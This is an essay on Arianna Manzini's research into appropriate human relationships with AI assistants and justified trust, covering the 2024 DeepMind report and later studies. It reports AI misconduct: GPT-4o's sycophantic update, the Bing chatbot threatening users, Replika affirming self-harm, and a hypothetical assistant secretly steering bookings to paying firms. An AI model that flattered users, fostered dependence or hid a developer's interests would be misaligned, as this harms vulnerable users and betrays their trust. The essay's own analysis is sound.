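# Arianna Manzini on AI assistants: appropriate relationships, justified trust and value alignment

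## Arianna Manzini's work and the 2024 report on AI assistants

Arianna Manzini is an ethics researcher who studies when people have good reason to trust AI systems and when their relationships with them become inappropriate. She worked on medical ethics and on trust in robots before her work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In April 2024 she and 56 co-authors published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length report on software that carries out tasks for a person rather than only answering questions. They aimed to give the first systematic treatment of the ethical and social questions that such software raises. The report has 20 chapters, and its title page lists Iason Gabriel, Manzini and Geoff Keeling as equal contributors.

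Manzini co-wrote all of her work on AI assistants. She led the 2024 report's chapters on relationships and on trust but did not write its chapter on value alignment, which provides much of the framework for those two chapters.

### From medical ethics to AI

In 2021 Manzini was at the University of Bristol's Centre for Ethics in Medicine and was also affiliated with the University of Oxford. She was publishing on the ethics of autism research, particularly the search for early markers, which are patterns in an infant's brain activity or gaze that might predict a diagnosis before signs appear in the child's behaviour. Scientists often follow babies who have an older autistic sibling, because about 20% of them will meet the criteria for autism at age three. They hope that support will work better if it starts while the brain is more plastic.

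Manzini, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical dimensions of translational developmental neuroscience research in autism*, argued that this plan makes it harder to meet three requirements for intervening. Clinicians need to know what they are intervening on, be able to assess the benefits and harms, and have good reasons to act. Prediction is unreliable, since some children whom experienced clinicians considered autistic in mid-childhood had not met the criteria at three. Researchers also disagree about what a good outcome would be. Some count a child as doing well once the child no longer meets the diagnostic criteria, while others look for skills that the child and the family value, such as making friends.

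Manzini and her co-authors wanted scientists to work through these questions in partnership with autistic people and their families. AIMS-2-TRIALS (2021), a European autism research programme, published a plain-language version of their recommendations, which include long-term studies of any early intervention and research into how younger siblings experience being enrolled. The paper was among its journal's ten most downloaded of the year. One of its questions recurs almost unchanged in the work on AI assistants: who decides what counts as helping someone when the person, the experts and the people offering help may want different things?

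Her other Bristol project was closer to AI. The University of Bristol's *Invasive procedures, engineering and innovation* page describes a publicly funded project on autonomous systems with "evolving functionality", meaning machines that change their behaviour as their surroundings change, without a human controller. Manzini's part was a qualitative study of how developers, end users and others understand trust in such machines, using swarm robots, soft robots and drones as cases. These machines may behave differently after people have started to rely on them, and an AI assistant that adapts to its user raises the same difficulty.

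### What counts as an advanced AI assistant

Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa have been on the market for over a decade, but the early versions used narrow AI for tasks such as interpreting spoken commands. The assistants that Gabriel and colleagues have in mind run on foundation models. Developers train these large models on broad data, much of it text from the internet, typically by having them predict the next word. They then adapt the models, often using human ratings of answers, and connect them to tools such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service, so that they can take actions as well as produce text.

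The report defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, across one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. The definitions chapter illustrates this with the example of booking a table for dinner.

The assistant is an agent because it works out the steps for itself, whereas a calculator or a translation program performs its task in a predetermined way. To book a restaurant, it identifies that it needs to ask what food the user likes, then checks the calendar for clashes, searches for restaurants and fills in the booking form. The natural language interface is the conversation, in which the assistant can ask for clarification as well as take orders. Acting for the user means that the assistant has some freedom in how it pursues the user's goal, such as which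 website to search, but may not change that goal by deciding that the user would be better off staying at home. An assistant that only makes bookings works in one domain, while one that also plans the user's finances and tutors them in French works in several.

A user's expectations constrain an assistant more tightly than instructions do. A user who asks for "somewhere nice" has not ruled out a restaurant two hours away with a non-refundable deposit, but would be surprised to end up there. On this account, the assistant should avoid any action the user would think unlikely, or check with the user first.

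Keeling, Gabriel, Manzini and the four others who wrote the definitions chapter thought the phrase "AI assistant" was too new and too loose to have a settled meaning. So rather than try to capture how people already use it, they built a concept that would pick out systems raising similar ethical questions, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They also defined assistants by function, meaning what the developers intend the system to do, rather than by what it can do. This allows for assistants that fail. If an assistant sends an email that its user would never have approved, the functional definition still classes it as an assistant, but a malfunctioning one. If meeting the user's expectations were a condition of being an assistant, the system would stop counting as one as soon as it erred.

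The definition also includes no moral test. A system that flatters its user or encourages dependence can still be an assistant, and whether it is a good one has to be argued elsewhere, including in the chapters that Manzini led. This seems right for a report whose readers will disagree about what assistants ought to do. Tying function to developers' intentions is more awkward, because a developer can intend several things at once. A company may design a companion app both to comfort people and to keep them subscribed, and the definition gives no way to tell which of these is the function.

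The boundaries of the category are also unclear. In the introduction, Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling list Google's Gemini models, Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi, all from the second half of 2023, among the earliest advanced assistants. The chapter on types of assistant, which all three also co-wrote, puts Gemini alongside ChatGPT in a separate class of "dialogue agents", whose purpose is conversation. Replika, the chatbot behind several of the report's examples of emotional attachment, is a companion that its developer, Luka, did not design mainly to plan and carry out tasks. So some of the evidence about how assistants might harm people comes from systems that barely meet the definition.

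In 2023, assistants that plan and act were still largely a forecast. By late 2026, agents that carry out long tasks on their own are in ordinary use, and they fit the definition better than the chatbots of 2023 did. The most ambitious assistant in the report would go further by learning its user's long-term goals and looking for chances to advance them, for instance by keeping a runner's training in mind when answering a question about food. It would need deep access to the user's digital and physical life, and the user would need full confidence that it had no conflict of interest.

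Whether a user could have that confidence depends partly on the developer, the report's term for whoever builds an assistant and decides how it behaves. This is usually a company, but can also be a research group, a collective or a state. The user's confidence also depends on value alignment, the fit between what an AI system does and the values and interests of the people it affects. Alignment has a technical side, which is how to make a system follow a given set of values or instructions, and a normative side, which is what those values should be and who should choose them when people disagree. Gabriel and Keeling treat alignment as a relation among the assistant, the user, the developer and society.

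### Ethics ahead of the evidence

Gabriel and colleagues call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because it deals with technology that often does not exist yet. To justify studying technology this early, they draw on David Collingridge's 1980 work on the difficulty of controlling it. People can still change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what it will do, it has spread and is hard to change. In 2023 large companies were putting assistants into platforms with billions of users, and few studies had examined how fluent conversation with a capable AI system affects people.

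The report takes a "sociotechnical" approach, which means it covers the model, its interactions with users, and the society around them both. Some problems appear only at the level of society. For example, if every assistant pushes hard for its own user, all the users may end up worse off than if the assistants had cooperated, even though each one did its job.

The report draws on evidence from computer science, psychology, economics, political science and several other fields, and on comments from outside experts. Much of this evidence concerns older technology. The chapter on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things that are not human, relies heavily on studies of social robots and voice assistants. In one study, people who felt familiar with their voice assistant, and whose assistant could chat and return their jokes, were reluctant to swap it for an equally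 capable one. That is real evidence of attachment, even though most of these assistants were simple systems that picked their replies from a prepared stock. In 2024, researchers could mostly only guess how much stronger the attachment would be to a model that converses freely. The trust chapter has a similar weakness, as its authors acknowledge. Researchers ran most of the studies of trust in AI in controlled environments, so the findings need checking in real settings.

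The authors expect that they missed some risks that will appear only when people use the assistants. They say the report probably has blind spots because subject experts did most of the writing, and they describe many of their claims as empirical conjectures. They encourage others to run experiments and to involve the people whom assistants will affect. The lack of participatory work is notable in Manzini's case, because partnership with the people concerned was a main recommendation of her autism paper, and her robotics study was about what developers and users think. The two chapters she led are better read as arguments about how relationships and trust can go wrong, with some predictions, than as findings about how often they do.

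The section on limitations leaves out a fairly obvious problem, which is that most of the people working out what developers owe to users were working for a developer. All but five of the 57 authors list an affiliation with Google DeepMind, Google Research or Jigsaw, another Google unit. Elsewhere they openly acknowledge that a developer's commercial aims can conflict with its users' interests, and in the trust chapter they call for outside governance partly because a company's internal processes "may lack real teeth". Their affiliations are a reason to look closely at what they ask of companies and how firmly, though they do not make the arguments wrong.

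### Who wrote what

Each chapter has its own byline, so readers can see Manzini's part in the chapters on relationships, trust and alignment. She also wrote the executive summary with Gabriel and Keeling.

| Chapter | First author | Manzini's place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Gabriel | second of three |
| 2. Definitions | Keeling | last of seven |
| 3. Technical foundations | Hendricks | not an author |
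| 4. Types of assistant | Iqbal | fourth of seven |
| 5. Value alignment | Gabriel | not an author |
| 6. Well-being | Tomašev | third of eight |
| 7. Safety | Kenton | not an author |
| 8. Malicious uses | Rodriguez | not an author |
| 9. Influence | El-Sayed | sixth of ten |
| 10. Anthropomorphism | Akbulut | fourth of five |
| 11. Appropriate relationships | Manzini | first of six |
| 12. Trust | Manzini | first of four |
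| 13. Privacy | Trask | not an author |

Gabriel and Keeling wrote chapter 5 by themselves. Gabriel is also an author of every other chapter in the table except the one on technical foundations, which probably explains why the idea of competing claims among users, developers and society appears throughout. Manzini's chapters use that idea, but she did not write its fullest statement. She also had co-authors on her own chapters. Chapter 11, for instance, takes the duties of doctors and therapists as a model for what developers may owe to people who depend on an assistant. Five other people wrote that chapter with her, including the philosopher Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh, so the model may not come from Manzini's years in medical ethics.

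Both of the chapters she led became conference papers later in 2024, again with Manzini as first author. The chapter on relationships became "The Code That Binds Us". The chapter on trust became a paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and its central term changed from "well-calibrated" trust to "justified" trust. She also co-wrote "All Too Human?", a 2024 paper on the risks of human-like AI that covers much of the same material as chapter 10. Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and James Evans later wrote a commentary in *Nature*, "We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents".

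## When a relationship with an AI assistant is appropriate

People disagree about what a good relationship with an AI assistant would look like, and some want no relationship with one at all. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) therefore set only a minimal standard. They call a relationship appropriate if it violates none of a short list of values. Within those limits, people can look for whatever they like in an assistant. The paper leaves open whether anyone should encourage relationships that meet this standard.

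The standard covers every conversational assistant, not only companion apps such as Replika, because users can grow attached to a system designed for teaching or office work. Later evidence supports this scope. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

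### What makes assistants different

Manzini and colleagues start from four features of assistants, one of which is the combination of human-like cues and long interaction. An assistant refers to itself as "I", states preferences and may have a human voice. It can also hold long conversations and draw on earlier ones, and people usually come to trust each other through repeated contact over time. Manzini and colleagues therefore add "over an extended period of time" to the 2024 report's definition of an assistant.

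In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) distinguish human-like cues that developers deliberately add, such as a name, a voice or a typing icon, from those a model picks up in training because people wrote the text it learns from. A company that wanted a less human-like assistant would have to do more than drop the name and the voice. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not help much, because people anthropomorphise largely involuntarily.

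Assistants also have more agency than earlier software, which is useful but makes it easy for people to hand over decisions they meant to keep. Their generality raises a different problem, because what is appropriate depends on the role, and a general-purpose assistant has no fixed role. People tell a therapist things they would not tell a shopkeeper, and teachers need safeguards that friends do not. In one example, a young person learning to code with an AI tutor begins to confide in it, and it becomes unclear whether the norms for tutors or for counsellors apply. Finally, people may come to depend on one assistant for many essential daily tasks, so that a single failure disrupts all of them.

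### Four values and four risks

To say when these features make a relationship inappropriate, the authors borrow values from the ethics of human relationships.

The *benefit* condition creates a presumption against a relationship that never benefits the people in it, or whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. It does not require every interaction to do some good. *Flourishing* is a term from virtue ethics, the tradition concerned with good character. Here it means the chance to grow into the kind of person one wants to be. The authors accept that flourishing may be a form of benefit, but they keep the two apart because "benefit" draws attention to particular, short-term effects, and "flourishing" to how a life goes over the long run.

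*Autonomy* means acting on one's own motives. Manzini and her co-authors make it concrete with the conditions for valid consent in bioethics: the person must have the capacity to consent, must decide voluntarily, without anyone else controlling the decision, and must know the relevant facts. *Care* comes from care ethics, which starts from the observation that people could not survive without others who look after them. At its core, care is a commitment to meet another person's needs. Since the caregiver usually holds more power, care also requires attention to the particular person and restraint in using that power.

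Each value corresponds to one risk.

| Value | Risk | What the authors ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Direct emotional or physical harm | Tests for toxic output and bad advice, safeguards before release, monitoring afterwards |
| Flourishing | Lost opportunities for personal growth | Research on how far to personalise assistants, whether to limit time spent with them, and whether to serve short-term wants or long-term interests |
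| Autonomy | Exploited emotional dependence | No design intended to create dependence, tests for dependence, meaningful consent over time |
| Care | Material dependence without commitment from the developer | Commitment to users' needs, steps to limit harm if a service ends, user participation, relevant expertise |

These requests vary in firmness. Autonomy comes with an outright prohibition, care with duties that a company could fail to meet, and flourishing with only design questions. Yet commercial pressure is probably strongest on flourishing, since a company that earns more when people use its product more has little reason to limit their time. With five of the six authors working for Google, it would have been useful to see them answer some of those questions.

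### Bad advice from a trusted source

The paper's evidence of direct harm is mostly anecdotal. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly threatened and insulted users, and later that year a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner suggested a recipe that would produce chlorine gas. According to the paper, people had often provoked such outputs on purpose.

A chatbot's bad answer is more dangerous when the user has a relationship with it, because people are readier to follow advice from something that feels like a friend, and more hurt when its replies become hostile. Manzini and her co-authors cite a study of Replika users which found that the companions sometimes said yes when users asked whether they should harm or kill themselves.

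Manzini and her co-authors argue that developers should reduce the likelihood of known harms "to a minimum". In a footnote, they acknowledge that this could mean the minimum that is technically feasible or morally permissible. They do not say which they mean, though a company deciding whether to release a model would need to know.

### Company without friction

The authors quote a Replika user who liked having a partner without family, friends or baggage: "I'm in control, and I can do what I want." They call such relationships "frictionless", a term from Vallor's earlier work. They warn that a companion that always agrees gives its user no reason to question their own assumptions, and that people who get used to such a companion may expect the same from other people or withdraw from them.

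Developers can make assistants frictionless deliberately, by maximising engagement. They can also do it by accident, through sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give people the answer they seem to want. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The case is therefore an example of direct harm as well as lost growth.

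The cause was close to what Manzini and colleagues had described a year earlier. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. It believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

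Evidence that people withdraw from others is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because those users spent less time with other people in person. The effect was small, with each standard deviation of early use associated, through continued use, with about 0.03 standard deviations lower well-being. The researchers adjusted for well-being at the start, but they measured later chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being in the same survey. Someone who became unhappy during the year may therefore have stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot.

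A randomised trial avoids that difficulty, though it addresses a narrower question. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers there assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a person and by around 2% in each of the other groups. The chatbot was a poor substitute for a peer, but the result does not show that it led anyone to withdraw from their peers.

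Other findings are more favorable to AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as a human stranger did. The review also points out a weakness in what appears to be the British Columbia trial: the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person. AI company seems able to comfort people, and whether it replaces human company seems to depend on how much they use it and what else they have.

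### Emotional dependence

Attachment to an assistant is not necessarily a problem. Manzini and colleagues compare its mild form to a child's fondness for a toy. It becomes emotional dependence when the user finds it so hard to part with the assistant that they can no longer choose freely. Someone could then use the attachment to manipulate the user, for instance into sharing more private data. The same can happen in human relationships, but the other person can also be hurt. Manzini and colleagues assume that an assistant has no feelings, so the user's anger or disappointment gives it no reason to behave better.

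In 2024 Manzini and her colleagues had little evidence of how dependence develops over time. Two large trials have since studied it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of them, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

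The researchers did randomly assign people to use text or one of two voices. With time spent held constant, people who used either voice were less dependent than those who used text, although this difference faded with heavy use. Manzini and colleagues had worried that a voice would make interactions more human-like and so deepen attachment, but this evidence suggests that more human-like interactions do not always make people more dependent.

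Kirk and colleagues varied the model's behaviour more directly by using a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which covers warmth, humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal investment in the user. They made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to intensely sociable. The 2,028 adults from their survey each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

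The relationship-seeking versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4. Meanwhile, people became sadder about ending conversations, and more so with the relationship-seeking versions. They also reported a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. After the month, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions had no better or worse emotional and social health than those who had talked to the colder ones.

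The researchers classed 23.0% of participants as showing signals of dependency formation, because they grew more distressed at parting while liking the model less. This figure covers everyone in the trial, including users of the cold versions, and is not a clinical diagnosis. The effect of the design was smaller, at about one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one.

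Attachment and appeal both peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking. A company that tuned its model only to be likeable could therefore end up near the setting that creates the most attachment, without intending to make anyone dependent. This weakens the paper's firmest recommendation, because a ban on designs *intended* to create dependence would not cover such a company. The call to test for dependence looks more useful, but the tests would have to run for weeks because the relationship-seeking versions looked best when people first used them.

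Neither trial shows much about exploitation, which, according to the paper, is what makes dependence a threat to autonomy. The closest measure in Kirk's trial is reliance, which includes acting on the model's advice. Relationship-seeking raised it by less than three points out of 100.

### Material dependence and the developer

Ending a relationship with an AI assistant can cause practical problems for the user. Manzini and her co-authors imagine a visually impaired person who decides not to register for a healthcare programme that would help them get around the city, because their AI assistant already does this and they expect it to continue. Nobody has manipulated them, and the assistant clearly benefits them and may give them more independence. But if the developer withdraws the assistant, they lose both the tool and the support they passed up.

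Manzini and her co-authors treat this as a failure of care if the developer has made no commitment to keep the assistant working. It may also be a failure of consent, since the user decided without knowing how long the service would last. A person's relationship with the same software, used every day in the same way, could therefore be appropriate or inappropriate depending on what the company has committed to do.

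This is the main reason Manzini and her coauthors treat the developer as a third party to every relationship with an assistant. The developer can change or end the relationship and faces few consequences comparable to the user's, while the user may not think of the developer at all. Including the developer also solves a problem with care as a value. If an assistant cannot care about anyone, it makes little sense to demand that it does, but the people who build and run it can take on that duty.

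In early 2023, Luka removed some features of its Replika companions and introduced safety measures that made them cooler towards users. Some users felt that they had lost a best friend, and one compared the change to a partner's lobotomy. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) cites a later Harvard Business School study that found causal evidence that the changes harmed users' mental health.

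The four values conflict here. A less intimate Replika may be less likely to harm its users or make new ones dependent, so benefit and autonomy favour the change. Judged by care, however, Luka failed the people who already relied on the old version. Manzini and colleagues do not rank the values, so their framework cannot settle whether Luka should have made the change. It does imply that Luka owed existing users some protection from the consequences, presumably including notice and help with the transition, though the paper does not list these measures.

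In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority said Luka's chatbot had no age checks and gave replies that conflicted with the protections Italian law gives to children and vulnerable people. The order addressed the risk of direct harm, but not what Luka owed to adults who were already attached to the chatbot.

Manzini and her co-authors model such duties on those of doctors and therapists, who have a duty of care because their patients are vulnerable and depend on them. They argue that if people come to depend on assistants in many areas of life, including for essential needs, the moral reasons behind those professional duties plausibly apply to developers too, though they do not claim that developers have the same legal or professional obligations. Therapists also offer a model for the assistant's manner, since their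 professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance.

The comparison explains why a developer might owe users more than an ordinary company owes its customers, but not how much more. A therapist who retires can refer patients to a colleague, but a start-up that runs out of money may have nobody to take over its users and no funds to keep its servers running. The authors say developers should stay out of areas where they lack the competence to meet a need. They do not say the same of developers who lack the money to keep meeting it, though continued funding seems at least as important for the visually impaired user.

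### How far the human comparison holds

The authors take all four values from relationships between people, and they raise several objections to doing so. Their working assumption is that an assistant has no experiences, so one objection is that it cannot care, flourish or suffer. They reply that people value some one-sided relationships, such as a parent's with a child, and that the differences between humans and assistants create many of the risks. This reply is persuasive for emotional dependence, which is dangerous partly because the assistant has nothing to lose. Pasandi and Pasandi reject the starting point, arguing that moral consideration should depend on the relationships AI systems form with people, without waiting for proof of consciousness. If they are right, a list of values that protects only the user is incomplete.

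Another objection is that some people want an AI because it is not human. One participant interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in relationships with AI companions, preferred AI to human partners because it is "always positive". The authors accept that such users may be looking for something human relationships do not offer, and call for research with users to find out what they need. The minimal standard allows for this, since it does not require an AI companion to resemble a human friend. But the worry about frictionless company still applies to the constant positivity this participant liked.

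In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues studied whether people apply human norms to AI. They asked 432 US adults about seven kinds of relationship, including teacher and student, close friends and romantic partners. Some participants judged pairs of humans, and others judged a human paired with a superintelligent AI ten years in the future. Both groups rated how far each party should show care, hold authority, trade favours or behave romantically.

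People in the survey often resisted applying norms of care and romance to AI, which suggests that human norms do not simply carry over. This weakens the paper's argument less than it seems to, because Manzini and colleagues place the duty of care on the developer. People also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, even when the human was the student and the AI the teacher, which fits the paper's concern for autonomy. The survey measured what people expect of an imagined AI, which may differ from how they treat a real one and does not settle how anyone ought to behave.

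A rival approach gives each kind of relationship its own norms. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that the right design depends on the role an AI fills, such as assistant or mental health provider. This offers more specific guidance than four general values. It works less well when the role keeps changing, as it does when the young coder confides in a tutor. In that case, a minimum standard for every role works better.

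The authors also acknowledge that their sources are Western and that they themselves come from or work in Europe or the United States. They ask for research on other cultures, and note that international medical studies have had to adapt consent to local ideas of autonomy, in some places by seeking a community's consent as well as an individual's. An assistant used across the world might need similar changes. The newer studies are of little use here, because Kirk's participants were British and Reinecke's were American.

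## When trust in an AI assistant is justified

The visually impaired user who skipped the healthcare programme trusted a company to keep a service running, probably with little evidence that it would. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask when such trust is reasonable. Earlier researchers had mostly studied how people come to trust AI systems, and some assumed that more trust is better because it leads people to adopt the technology.

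### Trust, reliance and confidence

In the philosophical sense that Manzini and colleagues use, relying on something means predicting what it will do from its past performance and acting on that prediction. People rely on an alarm clock in this way. Trust adds an expectation about the other party's motives, values or commitments. Someone who trusts a friend to feed the cat believes that the friend means well or will keep the promise, and is vulnerable if that belief is wrong.

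Confidence is different again. A patient in an unfamiliar hospital can have confidence in a surgeon whose character they know nothing about, because they know that licences, professional rules and courts constrain what surgeons do. Some philosophers argue that people who cannot judge the motives of those they depend on should have guarantees rather than need to trust, especially when the other side may have competing interests. Most people are in this position with technology companies.

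Trust can also be judged by whether the user's evidence supports it and whether the trusted party deserves it. A user who reads detailed but falsified safety tests has good reason to trust an assistant that is actually dangerous. Another user may trust a safe assistant only because it has a pleasant voice, and be right by luck. Manzini and colleagues think that actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters. But users can only act on the evidence they have, so the paper defines justified trust as trust based on good reasons to believe that the other party is trustworthy. A user who has such reasons can reasonably trust the other party, but is not wrong to hold back.

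The trust chapter of the 2024 report called for "well-calibrated" trust, which means trust that matches what the assistant can actually do and whose interests it serves. The new term, "justified" trust, shifts attention to what users have been able to find out, and so to the people who hold the evidence. The paper uses the term inconsistently, since its conditions for justified trust concern whether the assistant really is trustworthy. The simplest reading is that these conditions describe a trustworthy assistant, and the rest of the paper covers the evidence that would help users recognise one.

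### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think it is a category error to ask when trust in an AI assistant is justified. They argue that trust involves beliefs about motives and commitments, which AI systems don't have. On this view, people can rely on an assistant, as they can on a hammer, but they can't trust it or be betrayed by it.

Manzini and colleagues give three replies. First, people can trust an AI system in a derived sense, by trusting those who built or tested it. Second, many people experience their relationship with an AI as one of trust even though they know it is a machine, and this leaves them open to harm. Third, reliance, as philosophers define it, requires predictable behaviour, but AI systems are opaque and can act in ways that neither users nor developers intended. Trust involves uncertainty, so the authors conclude that the concept can apply to AI.

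Manzini and her co-authors concede that it may be a category error to trust an AI because one believes it has motives, and they put "betrayed" in quotation marks when writing about assistants. Their argument from uncertainty is also weaker than they suggest, because the weather is uncertain too and nobody thinks that farmers trust it. Their appeal to experience shows that people feel trust and can be hurt by it. This is a good reason to study the feeling, but it does not show that a machine is a proper object of trust.

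*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses a definition from economics, in which trust is voluntary exposure to risk based on beliefs about how the other party will behave. Under this definition, someone who acts on an AI's recommendation trusts the AI, whether or not it is conscious. But someone who climbs a ladder also trusts the ladder in this sense, so the definition settles the dispute over whether people can trust an AI mainly by broadening the meaning of "trust".

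The reply about developers is the strongest, because companies do make commitments and can break them. Even a critic who denies that machines can be trusted could accept nearly all of the paper's advice by replacing "trust" with "reliance" wherever the paper discusses the assistant and keeping "trust" for the developer.

### Two targets and two grounds

Users can trust the competence or the alignment of either the assistant or its developer, which gives four conditions for justified trust. Competence is the ability to do what one is supposed to do, and alignment is fit with the user's values and interests.

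| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | a.1: has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do | a.2: is aligned with the user's values and interests |
| **Developer** | b.1: has the competence to build an assistant with those capabilities | b.2: has the competence, motives and commitments to build an assistant aligned with the user |

The assistant's competence (a.1) matters most when users cannot check its work. Someone who knows little about money may let an assistant manage their finances and have no way to spot bad advice. Marketing can inflate expectations, and people tend to see more autonomous systems as more competent.

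Manzini and colleagues illustrate the question of the assistant's alignment (a.2) with a hypothetical medical assistant whose developer trained it on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their health. Its advice sounds convincing but is unsafe. They treat this as accidental misalignment because the developer wanted something else, but it could equally count as a lack of competence, so the boundary between competence and alignment as grounds for trust is not always sharp.

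The paper adds the developer's competence (b.1) to the earlier chapter's account, which defined competence trust as trust in the assistant alone. For example, a company might offer disabled people an assistant for independent living without finding out what they need or consulting experts in their care. The authors say that research on trust in AI often neglects this sort of misplaced trust.

Their example of a misaligned developer (b.2) is an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a trusted friend who chooses according to their preferences, but the developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access to the user. The assistant is competent and does exactly what its developer intended, so tests for accidental misalignment would not detect the problem. The user may even enjoy the hotel, and would notice something was wrong only if they knew which options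 the assistant had passed over.

According to the paper, an assistant can be trustworthy only if its developer meets both b.1 and b.2. That seems too strong a requirement on the developer's motives. A company with no particular goodwill might build an honest booking assistant because the law punishes hidden payments or because a rival would expose them. Its customers would then have reason to trust the rules around the company, and much less need to trust the company itself.

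### Too much trust and too little

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, studied how trust affects the use of AI advice. Each doctor in the study diagnosed 30 invented patients from their age, gender and symptoms. For each patient, the doctor chose one of four conditions, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and stated confidence, and could then change their answer. After learning the correct answer, the doctor rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

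The researchers looked at cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The AI was right about 71% of the time and the doctors, on their own, 74%, so always deferring to the AI or always ignoring it would have been a mistake.

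Each group had only 20 doctors, and the researchers measured trust but did not control it. Doctors who found the cases difficult may have both trusted the AI more and deferred to it more often. The figures therefore show that high trust was associated with accepting bad advice, but they are weaker evidence that trust was the cause.

Assistants also differ in competence in ways users would struggle to notice. When a model cannot answer a question correctly, it can guess or admit that it does not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess in these cases and has found that the rate varies widely between them. The measure leaves out questions a model got right, so a model that knows more could guess at a higher rate and still give fewer wrong answers overall. But a guess can read as fluently as a correct answer. Someone who has learned to trust one assistant's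 plain statements has little reason to extend that trust to another's.

Too little trust also does harm. Manzini and colleagues point out that people who refuse to use a good assistant may miss out on personalised teaching or help at work. If assistants become the way to reach healthcare or government benefits, these people may lose access to those too. Older people and communities that earlier technologies disadvantaged would probably lose more, because they may be more likely to distrust assistants. Underestimating an assistant's abilities can also be dangerous, since someone used to an older version may not realise that an update lets it make payments or imitate their voice on the phone.

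Many people who distrust assistants may be judging the evidence they have correctly. A community that past technologies have served badly has some reason for caution, and under the paper's definition it does nothing wrong by withholding trust. It would then be up to developers to supply better evidence, rather than users to be more trusting.

Good performance may not be enough to earn people's trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan their courses with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid choice and an AI tool caught it, and every participant ended up with a valid schedule. Participants had less trust in advisers who made the mistake, but they did not trust the AI more for correcting it. One correction is weak evidence that an AI is reliable, so they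 may have been right not to trust it more.

### Three levels of evidence

Manzini and colleagues want users to have evidence from the assistant's design, the practices of the organisation that builds it, and outside governance.

At the design level, developers should research safety and alignment, test assistants before and after release, and study how people respond to them. Such studies could show where a friendly manner helps, for instance by making a pupil more willing to work with a maths tutor, without misleading the pupil about what the tutor is.

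Srinivasan and Thomason tested a design of this kind. People answered science questions with help from a language model, Llama 3.1, which gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. When trust was high, users accepted 42% of wrong answers, compared with 56% in a group that didn't get these reasons. When trust was low, they rejected 44% of correct answers, compared with 65% in the other group.

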